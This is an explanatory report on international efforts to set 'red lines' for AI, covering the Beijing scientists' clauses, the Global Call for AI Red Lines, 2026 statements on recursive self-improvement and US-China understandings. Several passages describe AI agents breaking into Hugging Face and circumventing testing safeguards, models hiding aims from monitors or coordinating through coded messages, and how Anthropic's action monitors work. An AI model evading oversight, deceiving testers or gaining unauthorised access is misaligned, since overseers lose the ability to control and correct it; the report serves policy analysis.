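In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from an index Anthropic built using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At the fifth, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least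 "collaborates", but Anthropic put no measured area at full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company derived the index from internal records, such as Slack messages.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of their own. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

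Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to help make better models, and building a more capable new system counts as self-improvement under the clause. On the ordinary reading, this work does not breach the clause because the models cannot do it without human approval and assistance. Anthropic's supervisors write the prompts and oversee the results. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

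The companies' figures are limited evidence on this point because they mostly describe how staff use the models, while the clause concerns what the models could do unsupervised. Claude might lead a quarter of the work because it can do no more, or because Anthropic does not let it do more. More direct evidence, also largely from the company, points the same way as the figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the point on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, but said models could soon become capable of this.

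METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published their findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, they found that human researchers were still in control and AI served largely as a research assistant, but they also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster, and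 accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to verify.

A strict reader could still object that much of this work lacks "explicit" approval. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human. No person approves each step, though people do often intervene in the sessions they run themselves. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, Anthropic's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, including approvals. But such delays give companies a reason to replace individual approvals with standing permission.

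The objection depends on the assumption that every step needs approval. The signers wrote about "creating new AI systems", which suggests that people must approve the system as a whole, not each line of code. On that reading, it is enough for people to decide to train and release a model and to do some of the work.

The proviso would matter most at full autonomy, when an AI system finds a problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without human involvement. A company could still have one person approve the finished model. That approval would satisfy the clause on the loose reading but not on the strict one, because the person would not have assisted in creating the model. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works "under human supervision", and whether such a system complied would depend on how much the supervisors did.

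The Beijing clause also puts no limit on speed, so a laboratory can double its pace and still comply, as long as people approve each new system and help to build it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Under Anthropic's own policy, a doubling of the pace is a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed that threshold.

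Amodei proposed a different kind of limit, a waiting period before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days and committed Anthropic to 14. The wait would slow AI-assisted improvement even when people had approved every step, which the Beijing clause does not do. But it would not stop a system from improving itself without permission once the wait was over.

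## What did the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines add?

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting. The campaign brought the Beijing scientists' term "red lines" to a much wider public and added a deadline, but left out their list of prohibitions. The lead organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, worked with Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

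### The text and its deadline

The Global Call, a few short paragraphs long, names dangers including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and adults, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. The Beijing list does not include unemployment, disinformation or human rights violations. The Global Call also warns that AI will become harder for humans to control.

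The call does not use the word "extinction". In the comments on the launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a defender of the text argued that the word was unnecessary and would have done more harm than good. A commenter with experience of regulators agreed, writing that most regulators knew too little about the subject to engage with it, and that those who knew a little became more sceptical when they found that experts disagree about probabilities and timelines.

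The signatories want red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, about fifteen months after the launch. The organisers' own, much more modest plan suggests that by then the UN General Assembly could take up a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could open treaty talks. Either step would start negotiations without putting any red line into force. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes the goal as an "international political agreement", which is closer to the organisers' plan than to the call's text.

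As earlier steps, the organisers hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would define a clear and verifiable set. In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states "to begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

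### Who signed

The campaign began with more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations, and both totals had grown by the end of July 2026. According to its press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the initial individual signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers.

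Many of the newcomers to the subject were not AI scientists. They included the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, the head of Reporters Without Borders, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament, also signed. Their support makes the idea of red lines harder to dismiss as one profession's worry, although the signatories chose to sign and so are not a representative sample of any wider group.

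Employees of the leading AI companies signed the call, but the companies did not. The press release names Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists more than 30 others from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out.

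The Chinese signatories include four people from the Beijing dialogue: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Huang Tiejun. The official list also has:

- Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance
- Jie Tang, founder of the AI developer Z.ai
- Liang Zheng and Xianyuan Zhan, both of Tsinghua University
- Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI

At least four Chinese organizations signed in their own names: the Beijing Academy of AI, Zeng's institute, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai. Z.ai's signature is the most surprising, because the company builds large models and would have to follow whatever rules governments agreed on.

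Taiwan AI Labs also signed, as did Audrey Tang, whom the campaign lists as Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister. Beijing institutes and a Taiwanese ambassador rarely endorse the same document, but this one was easier for them to sign because it doesn't prohibit anything specific. The Chinese signatures on the Beijing statement are therefore better evidence of agreement on any given prohibition.

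### Ten examples in place of a list

The organisers deliberately left out a list of specific red lines. Even the core team was unsure how to word particular red lines, and thought that including a list would probably have wrecked the project. They wanted the wording to come from talks between scientists and diplomats. After the launch, Segerie wrote that the campaign was moving on to concrete red lines and that he had just run a workshop to prioritise them.

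The campaign's website gives ten examples of red lines that, in the organisers' view, "can command broad international consensus". The campaign does not endorse any of them, and according to a note on the page, the answers there may not reflect every signatory's opinion. Signing the call therefore does not imply agreement with any of the examples, such as the one on mass surveillance, whether the signatory is Chinese or American.

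| Example | Kind | Precedent cited with it |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI make nuclear launch decisions | Use | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | None |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | UNESCO recommendation |
| Passing off an AI system as a human | Use | None |
| Child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Use | None |
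| Superhuman persuasion that manipulates large populations | Use | None |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that can cripple critical infrastructure | Behaviour | None |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Biological and chemical weapons treaties |
| Copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation | Behaviour | Consensus of Chinese and American scientists |
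| A system that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Behaviour | Universal Guidelines for AI |

The division between use and behaviour is loose. The examples on cyberattacks and weapons appear under behaviour, but they restrict what developers may release and cover attacks that people carry out with an AI system's help. The persuasion example appears under use, although it applies only to systems that have scored above human experts in tests.

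The precedents also differ in government backing. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Universal Guidelines, from 2018, have the support of several hundred experts and dozens of civil-society organisations, but no state is a party to them.

Of the Beijing list's three lines on loss of control, only the one on self-replication is recognisable among the Global Call's examples. The Call adds "significantly" before "improving", which would exempt an agent that only installs a better search tool. It also drops the Beijing requirement of human "assistance", so a company that authorised a system to build its successor and then left it to work alone would comply.

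The Global Call drops power-seeking. The organisers do not explain why, but the concept is hard to define, and the shutdown example covers some of the same cases without needing a definition. A system with enough access to resist being switched off would break that line, however it got that access. The example would not cover a system that quietly gathered money or influence while its operators could still turn it off.

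The Global Call's red lines cover deception only as impersonation, which protects the public but not the designers and regulators whom the Beijing clause protected. This omission is odd, because the text warns that some advanced systems have "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior", and the organisers cite such behaviour as a reason to act in 2026.

### Surveillance, social scoring and the limits of state power

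Social scoring means rating people by their conduct, typically to decide how an authority will treat them. The scientists in Beijing had avoided both social scoring and mass surveillance. The organisers included both among the examples, which brought back disputes about how much power a state should have over its own citizens.

The organisers' stated reason is that governments have already agreed. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* that calls for a ban on both practices. The campaign's page counts 193 states behind it, including China. The United States was not a member at the time. The organisers also wanted red lines to "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks", and they presented the call as extending beyond AI science into human rights and diplomacy. Human rights organisations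 would have had less reason to join a campaign that ignored governments' use of AI against their citizens.

But a recommendation does not bind the states that adopt it, and it lets each government decide what counts as mass surveillance, so a state that runs face recognition on every street can call it ordinary policing. Participants in a December 2025 workshop held by The Future Society discussed a narrower ban, on monitoring, profiling or targeting people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. The word "lawful" weakens it, since a government that outlaws criticism could accept the ban and still monitor its critics.

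The same problem affects existing rules. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* cites China's controls on AI-generated content as an example of rules that already act as prohibitions, because providers must show that their models will not produce banned material on sensitive topics. Free-press organisations such as Reporters Without Borders regard such controls as censorship.

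The organisers' own evidence of agreement does not include surveillance. The six areas that recurred at their workshops were:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This list includes lethal autonomous weapons, so it also involves political conflict. Guterres has called for a legally binding ban on those that operate without human control, but armies that expect an advantage from them have reason to resist.

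### Disputes at the Athens Roundtable

The December workshop was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met that year in London. Participants worked in small groups under a rule against attributing remarks to speakers. The Future Society published the candidate red lines as ideas that "gathered notable support", without full consensus. It reported no vote or ranking, so the arguments for and against each line are the only guide to how much support it had.

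Weapons of mass destruction were the least difficult topic because treaties already cover them. Several participants preferred to extend those treaties to AI through court rulings and feared that a new treaty would be weaker. Even for these weapons, the participants thought rivalry between the United States and China made new binding commitments unlikely.

The groups discussed measures on loss of control that are more concrete than the Beijing clauses. One would ban AI systems from updating their own weights as they run, so that their abilities could not change faster than people could check them. Another would bar advanced models from accessing the hardware that hosts them and large financial and cloud computing services. An inspector could enforce this rule by checking what a model can access, without having to judge whether an increase in power is "undue". A third would ban coded messages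 hidden in ordinary-looking output, which models could use to coordinate without their overseers noticing.

The participants also described how each could fail. A capable model might get around the barriers or persuade a person to fetch what it could not reach. Self-improvement is gradual and, they noted, has already begun, so any threshold would look arbitrary. They expected governments and companies to claim that token human oversight was enough because they had to win the race against a rival such as China. They added that current monitoring tools may miss a model that hides its aims during testing.

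Red lines meant to protect the public led to debates about values. Several participants thought that waiting for measurable proof of psychological harm would mean never acting on manipulation, because the harm comes late and varies from person to person. Some wanted strict bans on AI products for children, while others replied that broad bans would infringe children's freedom of expression and leave them unprepared for a world full of AI.

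One proposal would let AI recommend actions in power grids, water systems and large financial services, but not carry them out without a person. The objection was that some governments might refuse, because countries slow to automate could suffer heavy economic losses. On weapons, the difficulty was checking whether a human who approves a strike has considered it or merely pressed a button. Some participants also doubted that the UN could produce strong rules on autonomous weapons with so many non-democratic states involved.

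The workshop also undercut the Global Call's timetable. Less than three months after the campaign asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, participants broadly agreed that the practical way forward was to build red lines step by step into public procurement, financing arrangements and sector rules rather than wait for an ambitious treaty.

### The September 2026 statement on self-improvement

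A year after the launch, the campaign's lead organisers chose limiting recursive self-improvement as their single priority. On 24 September 2026, again during the General Assembly, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect, a group that holds AI safety events alongside diplomatic meetings, in urging governments to limit it "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving systems would widen the gap and make every other risk harder to manage, including the threats to human rights and to children that the Global Call had named.

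Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, gave a technical reason at AI Safety Connect's conference that week. She said that as AI takes over more of the steps in building a model, it becomes "extremely difficult" to ensure that the new system pursues the goal people intended, according to El Cronista's *UN*.

The organisers objected that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They wanted governments to take the companies' limits as a starting point for a common threshold that outsiders could verify, and made three further demands:

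- Governments should clarify who is liable for harm, and an independent authority should make developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, including those they use only internally.
- Independent auditors should decide what to test and be free to publish what they find.
- Companies should report serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments should prepare an international response that includes ways to shut systems down.

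The restriction would end once self-improvement became safe, so it is closer to a capability threshold than to a red line. It is also more specific than anything in the 2025 text. The statement drops the ten examples and mentions human rights only as one of the things that uncontrolled AI would endanger.

By 28 September, four days after publication, only 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. They included none of the Chinese bodies that had signed the Global Call. Those bodies may just not have signed yet, but limits on self-improvement would apply to companies such as Z.ai, so the bodies' absence is more worth watching than it would be if the text made no specific demands.

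### How the unofficial statements compare

Recursive self-improvement had already come up in July 2026, when more than 200 people met near Rome for a conference on AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear weapons specialists and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that their Rome Declaration calls for measures to prevent fully automated self-improvement where people lack "the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems", and for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways of pacing automated AI research.

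The statements set different conditions on self-improvement. The Beijing signers required human approval and assistance, the Rome participants required the ability to monitor and halt the system, and the September signatories required safety. A company that approved and assisted a dangerous system's self-improvement would meet the Beijing condition but not the September one.

| Statement | Self-replication and self-improvement | Power-seeking | Deception | Political uses | Chinese signatories |
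|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Barred without human approval and assistance | Barred if it "unduly" increases a system's power | Barred if it misleads designers or regulators about the other lines | None | Yao, Xue, Huang and others |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Example only: barred without explicit authorisation | None; the shutdown example covers part of it | Example only: posing as a human | Examples only: surveillance, social scoring, autonomous weapons, nuclear launch | At least nine people and four organisations |
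| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Fully automated self-improvement barred unless people can monitor and halt it | None in Clarke's account | None in Clarke's account | AI in nuclear command | None named by Clarke |
| Statement on RSI, September 2026 | Self-improvement limited until it is safe; self-replication not mentioned | None | None | None | None by 28 September 2026 |

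## Have the United States, China and other governments accepted the same lines?

The United States and China have both said that people should keep control of AI. They have not jointly prohibited self-replication, power-seeking or deception by AI systems, and neither have the larger groups of countries that have issued statements on frontier AI since 2023. Ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came closest, naming self-replication and deception as possible sources of severe risk in a statement that the United States signed and China did not.

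The table compares nine documents and reported understandings, none of which is a treaty. For the two meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in late 2026, it uses each government's separate account.

| Document | United States | China | Which of the three behaviours it names | Wording on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | None; mentions only "deceptive content" | Warns of "unintended issues of control" |
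| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Self-replication and deception | Asks for meaningful human oversight |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | None | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | None | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | None | None |
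| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | None | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" |
| Trump–Xi summit, Washington, September 2026 | Own readout | Own readout | None | Chinese readout: AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | None | Lists loss of control as a risk; developers promise shutdown mechanisms |
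| Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary's account | State news agency's account | None | American account: humans involved in military decisions. Chinese account: AI "remains under human control" |

### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, a few weeks after the first IDAIS meeting, the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union together at Bletchley Park. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration accepted that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*). They committed to building risk-based policies but prohibited nothing. Their one reference to deception was to "deceptive content", meaning faked material that misleads the public, whereas the scientists in Beijing were worried about systems that mislead their own testers.

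Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in Seoul, two months after the Beijing statement. They recognised that severe risks could come from a system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, such as through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without "explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing clause had used almost the same words, "explicit human approval and assistance". But Western researchers who test AI systems were already using the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", so the ministers were not necessarily following the scientists.

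Unlike the Beijing clauses, the Seoul text leaves out power-seeking. It also drops the requirement of human assistance, so a system that copied itself without help but with permission would raise no concern under it. It treats replication and deception as risks to measure, and the governments agreed to identify capability thresholds, rather than red lines, at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations.

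China took part in the Seoul summit but did not join the ministerial statement, so its government has never endorsed the passage closest to the red-line clauses that Chinese scientists signed.

### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi made a much narrower agreement in Lima six months later, affirming the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This remains the clearest line the two governments share, because it covers one decision and both sides published it in matching terms.

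The understanding is a use red line, since it limits how a state may employ AI in its nuclear forces. It was easy to accept because neither president had any reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover AI systems that advise human decision-makers, such as those that analyse early-warning data or draw up options for a commander.

### Paris, New York and New Delhi

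The governments that met in Seoul had meant to settle their thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Transformer, which published a leaked draft of the Paris text, judged that it did not build on any of the commitments made at earlier summits. The final version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is mostly about access, sustainability and the effects of AI on society. According to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), China, France and India were among those that signed, while the United States and Britain did not.

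The United States and Britain objected for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. A British government spokesperson said the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", The Standard reported. Signing required little of China, because the text placed no limit on what Chinese developers could build.

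The American position hardened that September. Two days after the launch of the Global Call, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He objected to international authority but did not argue that any particular behaviour should be allowed. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his administration would develop an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, so the White House did not oppose every form of international verification.

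In February 2026 the United States and China signed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi. It favours secure and trustworthy AI, wider access and voluntary measures. It contains no red lines, though the Global Call's organisers had hoped for some. Kratsios repeated at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

### Geneva and Shanghai

All 193 UN member states took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Global Call's organisers had hoped it would produce a set of red lines. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records no agreed prohibition. It summarises a discussion among policy experts later that month. Some called Geneva a real opening for poorer countries, while others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

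Consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A government whose country hosts no frontier developer may see a ban on self-replicating systems as a rule for companies in other countries, whereas access to AI is a problem it has now. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

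A UN scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a founder of IDAIS, and Maria Ressa, who had announced the Global Call. The panel found that reliable methods of control were lagging behind the abilities of AI agents, and warned that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. Bengio and Ressa were well placed to advocate red lines at the UN, but as co-chairs they deliberately made no policy recommendations, including red lines, because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence.

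Ten days later in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed the year before. China presents it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability and close an "intelligence gap". Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They saw some progress on safety inside China, where AI law now includes the risk categories of international safety reports. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

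The United States had its own coalition. In June, it and 34 other countries issued a joint pro-growth statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. Neither coalition is organised around limits on AI systems.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The most ambitious government text of 2026, the Call for Control, came from smaller powers. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The signatories said that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They were referring to incidents such as the one in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

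The full text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
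- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed on the first day, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remained open for signature, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories at the launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026).

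The sentence closest to a red line is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It has the force of a prohibition but does not specify what would breach it. An agent that copied itself to an unapproved server would seem to be outside human control, but a government could argue that control had held if someone found and deleted the copy. Under the Beijing clause on replication, the copying itself would be a breach. The Call's thresholds are also weaker than red lines, because crossing one would lead to a meeting of states without requiring anyone to stop.

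The Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It also contains no request to slow down. Signing it did not require a break with Washington, since Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU had joined Pax Silica in June.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories included governments and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

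The official lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. These three probably signed later, since the text was open to new signatures and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they attended the meeting. The wording also differs. The Dutch copy and the host's, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits it.

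The Paris signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models, with attention to "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They don't mention self-replication, power-seeking or deception. Their most concrete commitment is for developers to build mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This resembles the shutdown example on the Global Call's website. But a copy that had escaped to someone else's server would no longer be within the developer's control, so the commitment would not cover the case that the replication clause was written to prevent.

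The French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the Global Call, said the declaration lacked teeth. It contains no shared limits on risk. But some of the centre's allies supported the Paris Call, including AI Safety Connect, the centre's partner in the September statement on self-improvement, and LawZero, Bengio's research organisation.

### Two readouts of one summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to restart intergovernmental talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). One argument for the talks, which has little to do with shared red lines, is that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, made this argument at an Asia Society event in San Francisco.

 

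The two presidents ended their September summit at the White House without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government then published its own account, and War on the Rocks (2026) quotes the relevant parts of both.

According to the American readout, the two countries would set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", hold the next exchange by November 2026, and open "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese readout uses the term AI and is less definite about the talks, which the two sides "can continue". It also includes the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", which is absent from the quoted American passages, and a promise to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

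China had already stated this principle in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The phrase does not specify which humans. War on the Rocks observes that China regards AI as a possible danger to the regime and the party as well as to international security. Beijing could therefore understand human control partly as control by the party, while a Western signatory of the Call for Control might think of independent evaluators.

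Bessent described the American side of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". His wording was closer to China's than the September readout had been, but he named nothing that either country would forbid.

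### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans "involved in any military decisions" by AI and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both sides wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

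The Chinese account is more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), reported that Xi had urged the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence does not mention military decisions. The main evidence for the military understanding is therefore Bessent's description, whereas both governments put the nuclear understanding in writing in 2024.

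If Bessent described it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but in looser terms. In 2024 the presidents spoke of human "control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, they spoke of humans being "involved", which would include an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it. The scope is also uncertain, because Bessent first said "any military decisions" and then only "major" actions and operations, and each army could define "major" for itself. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Those plans are compatible with the understanding if small operations don't count as major.

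The Shenzhen understanding limits what armed forces do with AI, so it is a red line on use, like the nuclear one. Even with every commander involved, an AI system could still copy itself, gain access it did not need, or mislead the engineers testing it. The two governments have come closest to agreement on conventional warfare, which the scientists in Beijing left off their list. They have said nothing in common about the three behaviours on that list, which are self-replication, power-seeking and deception.

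### Why analysts speak of confidence-building

Arms control limits what states may have or do, and usually includes a way to check compliance. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and improve communication between rivals, so that neither starts a conflict by mistake. War on the Rocks classifies the AI dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures because they restrain neither country's AI development, leave the balance of power unchanged, and have no means of enforcement or verification.

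The obvious precedent for an AI channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It removed no missiles, but the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid being misunderstood. In 1987 the two governments added centres for reducing nuclear risk, whose work they later extended to cyber incidents. An AI channel could serve a similar purpose. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly led to war between the United States and China.

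A channel might also help with self-replication. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and began running on servers in China, an early warning could help Chinese officials find it and might persuade them that it wasn't a deliberate attack. But the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and a company or government would have to admit that it had lost control of a system. The warning would also come after the model had escaped, while the Beijing signers wanted to prevent such systems from being able to copy themselves at all.

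War on the Rocks gives several reasons for not expecting arms control soon. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in another. AI has both civilian and military uses, so cheating is hard to detect, and states don't want to reveal what their systems can do. Neither side yet knows how large the military advantages of AI will be, which makes both reluctant to give any up. States can also abandon voluntary confidence-building measures at any time, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

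### The deadline at the end of 2026

By late November 2026, governments had not met the Global Call's deadline. No group of governments had agreed on a list of red lines for AI systems or on a way to enforce one.

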